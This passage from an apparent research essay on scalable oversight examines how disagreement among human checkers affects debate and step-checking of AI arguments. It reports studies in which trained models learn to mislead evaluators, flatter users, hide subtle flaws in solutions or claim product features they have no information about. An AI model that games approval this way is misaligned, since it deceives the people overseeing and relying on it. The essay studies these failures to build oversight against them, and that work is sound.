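A majority of five accepts a bad step 16% of the time and a good one 94% of the time, so it does better than a single checker on both. If all five must accept, the probability of acceptance is p⁵, which is 0.2% for a bad step and 33% for a good one. A majority of 15 would accept 5% of bad steps and over 99% of good ones, and with enough independent checkers the errors would nearly disappear.

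Now suppose nobody makes a mistake, but 30% of people use a looser standard. The step goes from "gunmen shot a man in 1993" to "he died that year", and it passes only under the looser standard. A randomly chosen checker again accepts with probability 0.3 and a majority of five accepts 16% of the time, so the votes look the same as they did when the cause was error.

Adding votes here only makes the estimate of the 30% more precise, and doesn't show which standard is right for the argument. A large panel will almost always reject the step because most people use the strict standard. If 70% of people used the looser one, the panel would almost always accept the step.

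The two causes also lead to different results over a whole argument. Suppose the same five people check ten such steps. If their errors are independent, the chance that every step gets a majority is about one in 75 million. If the cause is a lasting difference in standards, all ten steps pass whenever at least three of the five use the looser standard, which happens 16% of the time.

Pooling checkers' verdicts can even increase the share of bad steps that are accepted. Suppose half of all bad steps are obvious, and each checker accepts them 5% of the time, while the other half are subtle, and each checker accepts them 55% of the time. A single checker still accepts 30% of bad steps on average. A majority of five accepts about the same share, but a majority of 101 accepts 42%, because it approves most of the subtle ones.

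### Two experiments with people

Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran the closest human test of the whole scheme. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Participants each saw one step in isolation and estimated how likely the claim was, given its support. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones, with about four steps per argument and seven or eight estimates per step.

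Participants disagreed widely about individual steps, so the result depended on how Ought pooled their estimates. The "1st percentile" in the table is close to the lowest estimate anyone gave.

| Estimate that counts for each step | Estimate needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% |
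| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% |

The setting that best avoided false claims accepted ten true claims and one false claim, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Ought chose that setting after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new claims.

The errors were not independent. For most steps, the average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false, so averaging more people's estimates would not have corrected the mistake. Ought also examined the failures under one intermediate setting. In eight of the nine false claims that passed, participants did not notice that key evidence was missing. Ought judged many of these steps too complex, which is also evidence against the first premise. In eight of the 21 failures overall, the claim was arguably not clearly true or false, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings.

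Checkers who all read the same AI's argument have another source of shared error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model they knew was usually but not always correct, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. On average they became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their final answers were right about 74% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

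The participants moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so their research had some value. They were also laypeople given specialist questions, and a single step should be easier to check. But a developer who pooled their verdicts would mostly have recovered GPT-4's answers.

### Five rules for a split verdict

When checkers disagree, a developer can follow the majority, require unanimity, abstain, send the step back for rewording, or pass on the distribution of votes. The table compares four procedures, with a single checker for reference, using the earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 and independent errors. "Abstain" means that the developer accepts a step that gets at least four of five votes, rejects a step that gets at most one, and leaves the rest undecided. "Send back" means that each undecided step goes to new panels of five checkers until one panel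 gives a clear verdict. The table leaves out any effect of rewording in order to isolate the effect of the extra votes.

| Rule | Accepts a good step | Accepts a bad step | Accepts ten good steps | Accepts nine good steps and a bad one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 80% | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 16% | 55% | 10% |
| Unanimity of five | 33% | 0.2% | 0.001% | Almost never |
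| Abstain | 74% | 3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Send back | 99% | 6% | 91% | 5% |

Majority voting takes little effort, but it rejects nearly half of sound ten-step arguments. If raters disagree because they apply different standards, majority voting adopts the majority's standard without anyone having chosen it.

Requiring unanimity protects against bad steps, but it would accept only about one sound ten-step argument in 70,000. A developer could use the rule only if checkers almost never rejected good steps. If each checker accepted 99% of good steps, a panel of five would unanimously accept 61% of sound ten-step arguments. The rule also gives every checker a veto, so each step must meet the strictest checker's standard.

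Abstention also loses many sound arguments, though it doesn't label them wrong. Jacovi and colleagues in effect abstained when they set disputed answers aside. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defends this policy for high-stakes decisions. It holds that people will still disagree even after long reflection, and that an AI system that recognises a disagreement can usually wait while people deliberate further. The policy therefore works only if the decision can safely be delayed.

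Sending steps back performs best in the table, and takes an average of 6.7 verdicts for a good step and 8.9 for a bad one. The gain comes from asking fresh people only when the first ones disagree, and depends on people making independent errors. If a step divides people evenly because they apply different standards, the final verdict is equally likely to go either way, however many panels vote, unless the developer chooses a standard. When the cause is an ambiguous word or a missing premise, rewording the step can resolve disagreement that extra votes can't. But the new wording may hide a fault, so checkers should see the old version next to the new one.

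Passing on the distribution of verdicts for each step leaves the decision to whoever uses the argument, but that person can't tell from the separate distributions how many people would accept the whole argument. If 90% of checkers accept each of ten steps and the same people object every time, 90% accept the whole argument. If the objections are independent, 35% do, and if each checker objects to exactly one step, nobody does. The developer therefore needs to record who gave each verdict as well as the totals.

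### Random human judgment in debate theory

Researchers have studied fallible judges most precisely in the theory of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which one is right. To prove results, they model the person as an oracle, a function that returns an answer to any question.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, allow the oracle to be random. Their theorem assumes that:

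- each human answer is an independent random yes or no, with a probability that depends only on the question
- the full procedure, run with such answers, reaches the correct result more than two thirds of the time
- small changes in the answer probabilities have a limited effect on the result.

The third assumption is called K-Lipschitz continuity. Let O and O′ be two oracles, and let P and P′ be the probabilities that the procedure accepts when it uses each of them. Then

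|P − P′| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

The paper illustrates the method with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater leaves out a study and states that people would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If the other debater objects, human raters judge the study. The first debater wins if the share of raters who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

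The first assumption can therefore hold even when raters disagree, because the correct answer is the distribution of their labels. It can also hold when each rater is consistent. If 30% of people always accept a step and 70% always reject it, choosing a new person at random for every question still produces independent answers. Independence fails if the same few people answer many questions, as the ten-step example showed. The probability also depends on the pool of raters, so the debaters and the developer need to assume the same pool.

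The third assumption is a bigger problem for step checking. Suppose one randomly chosen checker judges each of ten steps, and an argument passes only if all ten accept. If acceptance falls from 100% to 99% per step, it falls from 100% to about 90% for the argument, so K is about 10. K grows with the number of steps, and the number of human answers that the theorem requires grows with K². For long arguments, checking every step would take fewer human answers. Even with K = 1, the published constants require millions of answers to the disputed question, so the theorem is a proof of principle rather than a practical method.

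Taking a majority vote on each step makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the pool of checkers where people mostly agree, but more sensitive where they are evenly split, so a small change can reverse the outcome on a borderline step. If the share of people who would accept a step rises from 50% to 51%, the chance that a majority of 101 checkers accepts it rises from 50% to 58%.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds this concern into its debate rules. One AI breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other can win by showing that the result depends too much on small errors in them. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and the first AI says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of the papers must be misreported, so checking one of the supposedly supportive papers at random exposes a lie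 at least a quarter of the time. If the first AI instead cites 50 supportive papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could change the outcome, so the other AI may have to check all 50.

Li and colleagues conclude that people should be suspicious of arguments that rely on fuzzy judgments and would fail if any one of those judgments changed. A deductive proof that passes only if every step passes is an extreme case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which describes an earlier protocol with a similar requirement, accepts that a sound argument will lose if it is too unstable. The prover needs only one stable argument for its conclusion, but some true conclusions may not have one.

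Li and colleagues write about fuzzy judgments, but their oracle gives one fixed answer to every question. Label variation contradicts the assumption of a single answer unless the developer first defines that answer, for instance as the majority verdict of a specified group.

### Systematic error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when judges are wrong about particular kinds of question. This is also a weak point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and theirs concerns an AI that does research inside a company and learns honesty by debating before a simulated human judge. They assume that the human inputs "sufficiently reliably reward correct answers, over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". They split this into the claims that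 human judgments have limited systematic error compared with reality, and that the simulation has limited systematic error compared with the human judgments. They expect random errors to average out during training.

Some label variation is harmless under this assumption. If checkers accept good steps 80% of the time and bad ones 30%, good steps still earn more reward on average, whether the dissenters are careless or strict. Training goes wrong when checkers accept a bad step more often than a good one. Nearly all annotators accepted the unsupported words "said the report", for example, while most people outside New Zealand would reject the valid step about Tauranga. More training would reinforce the preference for the bad step.

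The assumption also requires each question to have a correct answer. If ten people are a borderline case of a crowd, nobody can measure the checkers' error "compared with reality" until the developer has decided what counts as a crowd. Buhl and colleagues recognise a related danger, that an AI could define a term differently in different subclaims. If each judge sees only one subclaim, every part may look right even though the whole argument is invalid.

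One response is to assume that people err on at most a fraction ε of questions, though no one knows which. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by a researcher at AISI, makes this assumption and lets the debater who attacks a claim change up to that fraction of the human answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, a claim wins only if some argument for it survives every such change.

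Several 2026 papers use a similar condition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves that a person can check one AI's computation with few human judgments if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. It suggests meeting this condition by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the checking more efficient by returning the AI to an earlier state and questioning it again, but keeps the same condition.

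Label variation can violate this condition if people apply different standards. Suppose a computation depends on the answers to 1,000 questions and tolerates 50 wrong ones. Majority voting may reduce the careless errors to ten. But if 100 of the questions concern steps that are likely but not certain, replacing a mostly strict panel with a mostly lenient one changes all 100 answers at once.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat the human as a fallible checker rather than the source of correct answers. They require limits on how often a check passes a false claim, whatever the AI does, and on how often the person performs the check incorrectly. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected. For example, if a person performs each check correctly 98% of the time and one failed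 check leads to rejection, a true claim may survive ten checks only 82% of the time and fifty only 36%. Their model covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it excludes borderline cases.

People may correct some systematic errors if they hear the other side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges corrected such errors in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In step checking, a developer could show each checker the best objection to a step before asking for a verdict.

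A developer who relies on a limit such as ε has to estimate it. In the discussion below the AISI post, a reader asked how to do that for questions without known answers. The reply suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of expert teams who have more time. Such a team will probably catch more of the hidden flaws. On a borderline step, though, the experts may also split, and their votes can't supply the missing standard. The estimate also has to use the kind of steps the AI will present, because people who err on 1% of ordinary steps could err on most of the AI's steps if it has learned which ones they get wrong.

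## Borderline steps written by an AI trained to be accepted

Unlike the sentences in SNLI, which stayed the same however people labelled them, a prover's steps change if the developer trains it using the checkers' verdicts as the reward. The prover will write more of whatever checkers accept, which includes sound steps and the kinds of faulty steps that checkers tend to miss. An agreement rate measured on the prover's early steps may therefore not hold for later ones.

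### Ten attempts at a bad step

Suppose each of five checkers accepts a bad step with probability 0.3, so that a majority accepts it 16% of the time (16.3% before rounding). If the prover makes ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.163)¹⁰ ≈ 0.83.

Each checker accepts a good step with probability 0.8, so a majority accepts it 94% of the time on the first attempt and almost always within ten. A good step is about six times as likely as a bad one to pass on the first attempt, but only 1.2 times as likely to pass within ten, so acceptance within ten attempts is weak evidence that a step is good.

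The calculation assumes that all ten attempts are equally bad, that a new panel judges each one, and that the developer keeps whichever version passes. If the same five people judge every attempt by fixed standards, and rewording doesn't affect their judgments, the probability stays at 16%. But rewording a borderline step often does affect how people judge it.

This can happen even if the prover never resubmits a rejected step, because it writes many steps during training, and the training shifts it towards the ones that passed. It doesn't have to intend to deceive or know that a step is bad.

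This selection can change how often checkers agree even if the checkers stay the same. In the earlier mixture of bad steps, half are obvious (each checker accepts 5% of them) and half are subtle (each accepts 55%). Two checkers agree on about 70% of these steps. A majority vote of five checkers passes 0.1% of the obvious steps and 59% of the subtle ones. If training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often it passes, nearly all the bad steps are subtle after one round, and agreement on the bad steps falls to about 50%.

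Agreement between checkers can also rise while the steps get worse. If the prover starts making more unsupported additions like "said the report", which 97 of 100 annotators accepted, two checkers will agree on 94% of such steps, nearly always because both accept them. A developer therefore can't detect this change by monitoring agreement. Someone has to audit a sample of the current prover's accepted steps, with more time than the checkers had.

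### Models that learned from approval

The best-known experiment on this problem tested whole answers, not single steps. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings or from a program that imitates them.) The researchers used ordinary training methods and did not ask the models to mislead anyone. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

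| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the correctness of the models' outputs. Evaluators missed more errors in the trained models' outputs even though they spent at least as much time on them, so haste doesn't explain the increase. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

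Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later weakened this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the program scoring the answers was never given the stories. The model writing the answers was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

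Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the two story experiments with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would give 50%), and they found no sign that the model was earning reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, the other story experiment or the programming experiment. Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often lack the time to read everything.

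Both sides accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how often ordinary training leads a model to act on it. The re-run suggests that a model will learn to be correct if it can and if correct answers are rewarded more, so a prover with a sound argument may have little reason to write a borderline one. The danger is greater when the prover can't find a sound argument, or when the checkers' verdicts hardly depend on whether the step is valid.

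Other evidence doesn't depend on the disputed experiment. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a prover only for convincing a much smaller model that its solutions to school maths problems were correct. Nothing in the reward favoured wrong answers, but against the weaker checkers the prover still reached a point where fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. The checkers were programs, so the result doesn't show how quickly the same thing would happen with people.

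*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the wording and correctness of small models' answers in simulated shopping, before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The shopper could see only the products' prices and had to ask the assistant about everything else. When the assistant had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, one model claimed that the product had it in 21% of cases before training and 85% after. Its internal probability estimates changed less than its claims, which suggests that it had not simply become confused about the facts.

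Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some cases" became 27% more common by the study's measure, and true but misleading statements became 58% more common. One example of a misleading statement is saying that a fund has had strong returns without mentioning its high risks. The professor's answer about his student's paper was also true but misleading.

After training, the misleading truths harmed shoppers' decisions nearly twice as much as before, while the vague qualifiers no longer did measurable harm. So a rise in vague language doesn't by itself show that people are being misled. The counts are also rough, because a language model did the classifying and people given the same task barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18).

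The problem has also occurred in a widely used product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems have failed this way, but point out that the failures came from users' feedback. Paid annotators who follow instructions, as step checkers would, may be less easily swayed by flattery.

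### What these experiments leave open about single steps

These experiments show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct. None of them had people judge borderline entailment steps before and after training, so it is an inference that a prover would become more convincing by using more ambiguous and vague words and leaving out more premises.

One result from Kirchner and colleagues makes the inference more plausible. They also trained a "sneaky" prover, which earned reward for wrong solutions that the model checker accepted. Its early solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while its later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw. When GPT-4 scored the solutions piece by piece, the average score rose over training, but the lowest score in each solution stayed very low. In one late example, the prover mistranslated a phrase into an equation. Unlike an ordinary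 prover, however, this one was rewarded for being wrong.

To test this directly, researchers would take a prover that can write both sound and borderline steps and train it on the verdicts of a panel of checkers. They would then show experts accepted steps from before and after training, without saying which are which. If the inference is right, the later steps should contain more unstated premises, or more words whose meaning decides the verdict. Training a second prover on the experts' verdicts would show whether the change came from the panel's mistakes or from training in general.

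### Making the prover commit to a meaning

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics puzzles. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. They narrowed their dispute to a small claim, which the judge decided. The team found that the dishonest debater could exploit an ambiguous word by changing its meaning between parts of the argument, a fallacy called equivocation.

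The team's simplest example is the false claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7). The argument is that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each part is true only if "between" includes the endpoints.

| "Between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5 | Two primes between 5 and 10 | Does the total of five follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
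| Both ends | True | True | No, because 5 counts twice |
| The upper end only | True | False | Yes |
| The lower end only | False | True | Yes |
| Neither end | False | False | No, because 5 is left out |

Each part of the argument is correct on some reading, but no single reading makes all the parts correct. A debater can therefore defend whichever part the opponent attacks. Step checking can fail in the same way, even if nobody deliberately changes the meaning. If a different checker judges each part, and each chooses the reading that makes that part correct, the whole argument passes.

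The physics debates produced harder cases. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. The judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who used ambiguous phrases, because honest debaters also used them, as they had little space to explain unfamiliar ideas.

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano describe for AI debaters in *Debate update*. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question this copy, which has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the answer narrows the table to the rows that fit it, and further questions can settle the rest. The opponent then attacks the part that fails. If several copies give different answers, the opponent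 can show the judge the inconsistency.

A developer could use the same method without a debate by questioning copies of the prover about a key word and showing the answer next to every step that contains it. The main limit is that someone must first notice that the word is ambiguous, and readers often miss a second meaning unless someone points it out. Cross-examination also helps less with vague words, because the copies may all answer that a crowd is "a large group of people" without settling whether ten people are a crowd.

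### An opponent who points out the gap

An opponent can also help when every word is clear but the conclusion doesn't follow. Barnes and Christiano report that dishonest debaters sometimes made correct claims that were misleading as a whole. The rules required the opponent to dispute one of the claims, but none of them was false. The team therefore added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together. In the Philip Morris example, the opponent could use this question to name a company that makes a product under licence without owning the brand.

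Buhl and colleagues summarise experiments up to 2024, in which debate usually made human and AI judges more accurate. The exceptions were mainly studies where the debate had fewer rounds or the debaters had less of an information advantage over the judge. On a borderline step, however, an opponent can object even to a defensible reading. The checker can learn from the objection what the verdict depends on, but not which standard to apply.

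The opponent must also be able to find the gap. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument containing a few faulty steps that neither debater could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but can only tell the judge that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If the judge examines a step, it is almost always correct.

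Some honest arguments look the same to a judge as obfuscated ones. Both can be long, depend on many steps and face an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano believed that obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

Two honest arguments from the debates had about 30 claims each, even though the debaters had expanded less than half of the full argument. On the claims at the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was practically certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident. That is unrealistic, given how far apart even averaged ratings of the same sentence pair were in the uncertain NLI dataset.

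The difference between 96% and 99% matters because small doubts add up. If 30 independent claims are each 96% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

Random checks are little help with an argument like this. If one of the 1,000 steps is faulty and the developer checks ten at random, the chance of including the faulty one is 1%. If a panel of five checks every step, the majority will probably reject the faulty one, but with the probabilities used earlier it would also reject about 6% of the good steps, or around 58. The developer would then have to find the real fault among the false alarms.

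### Rejecting when in doubt

A developer can make acceptance harder by requiring all five checkers to accept a step. The bad step that each accepts with probability 0.3 then passes within ten attempts only about 2% of the time. A good step passes only 33% of the time at the first attempt but 98% of the time within ten attempts, so requiring unanimity blocks fewer sound arguments if the prover can try again.

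These figures again assume a new panel for every attempt, and they depend on how convincing the bad step is. A step that each checker accepts with probability 0.55 would still pass a unanimous vote within ten attempts about 40% of the time. If training moves the prover towards such steps, a threshold that was strict enough at the start may become too lenient.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies the same caution to arguments whose flaw nobody can find. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and a second AI, the estimator, gives each one a probability. To win, the prover has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI knows where the flaw is, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable. The burden of proof is therefore on the prover, whereas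 in earlier debates the opponent lost if it couldn't find the flaw.

The paper proves that, on average, an honest estimator can win against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. The drawback, as already mentioned, is that sound but unstable arguments lose. The result is theoretical. The latest version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem. The original definition of an argument's stability used the wrong kind of probability.

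The prover can show that a probability is wrong only if a correct answer exists, so the developer has to define that answer first for a borderline step, such as the one about the crowd.

### Stating the missing premises

If the prover must list every fact a step relies on, the step is less likely to pass just because one checker supplied a convenient assumption and another didn't notice that anything was missing.

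But if the prover's reward still depends on acceptance, training will favour premises that sound true. "Any company that makes a product owns its brand" would repair the Philip Morris step, and a hurried checker might accept it. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, claims without evidence became 56% more common after training, so training for acceptance can affect what a model asserts as well as how it reasons. The developer should therefore base part of the reward on a separate check of the listed premises.

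The prover may also leave a premise off the list, and checkers may miss the omission, as the experts who re-examined pairs from the third RTE challenge often did.

### Training the prover to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues changed how the prover writes an argument, whereas the remedies so far change how people check one. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers to school maths problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

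The researchers then trained a prover and a second model that checks its solutions, called the verifier, in alternating rounds. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. It earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when helpful, and for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted when sneaky. Each new verifier trained on solutions from earlier provers, so it learned from errors that had fooled its predecessors. This addresses the drift because the verifier's training examples change along with the prover.

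Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training used the verifier's judgments and not theirs. A pilot study, which the researchers describe as potentially flawed, found that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method worked with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It was unstable when the verifier was much smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. A developer who wants to replace the verifier with people would have to find out whether a similar limit applies to people.

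The clearer solutions were less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that Kirchner and colleagues' checkable prover had an accuracy of about 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. They propose dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to find the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution to be easier to check without changing the answer.

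In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver answered 57.0% of the test problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, while a single prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. The translation therefore preserved almost all the solver's accuracy, though the experiment used small, old models on school maths. The translated solutions looked shorter and better organised, but they didn't test whether people could check them more accurately. If the solver's answer is wrong, a faithful translator will present that wrong answer clearly, which helps only if the clearer version makes the mistake easier to see.

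Both methods also need problems with known answers. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if one of its steps doesn't follow. This was common among the olympiad solutions in ProcessBench. Such training could therefore reward a clearly written solution with a bad step, unless the developer also has a reliable way to judge the steps.
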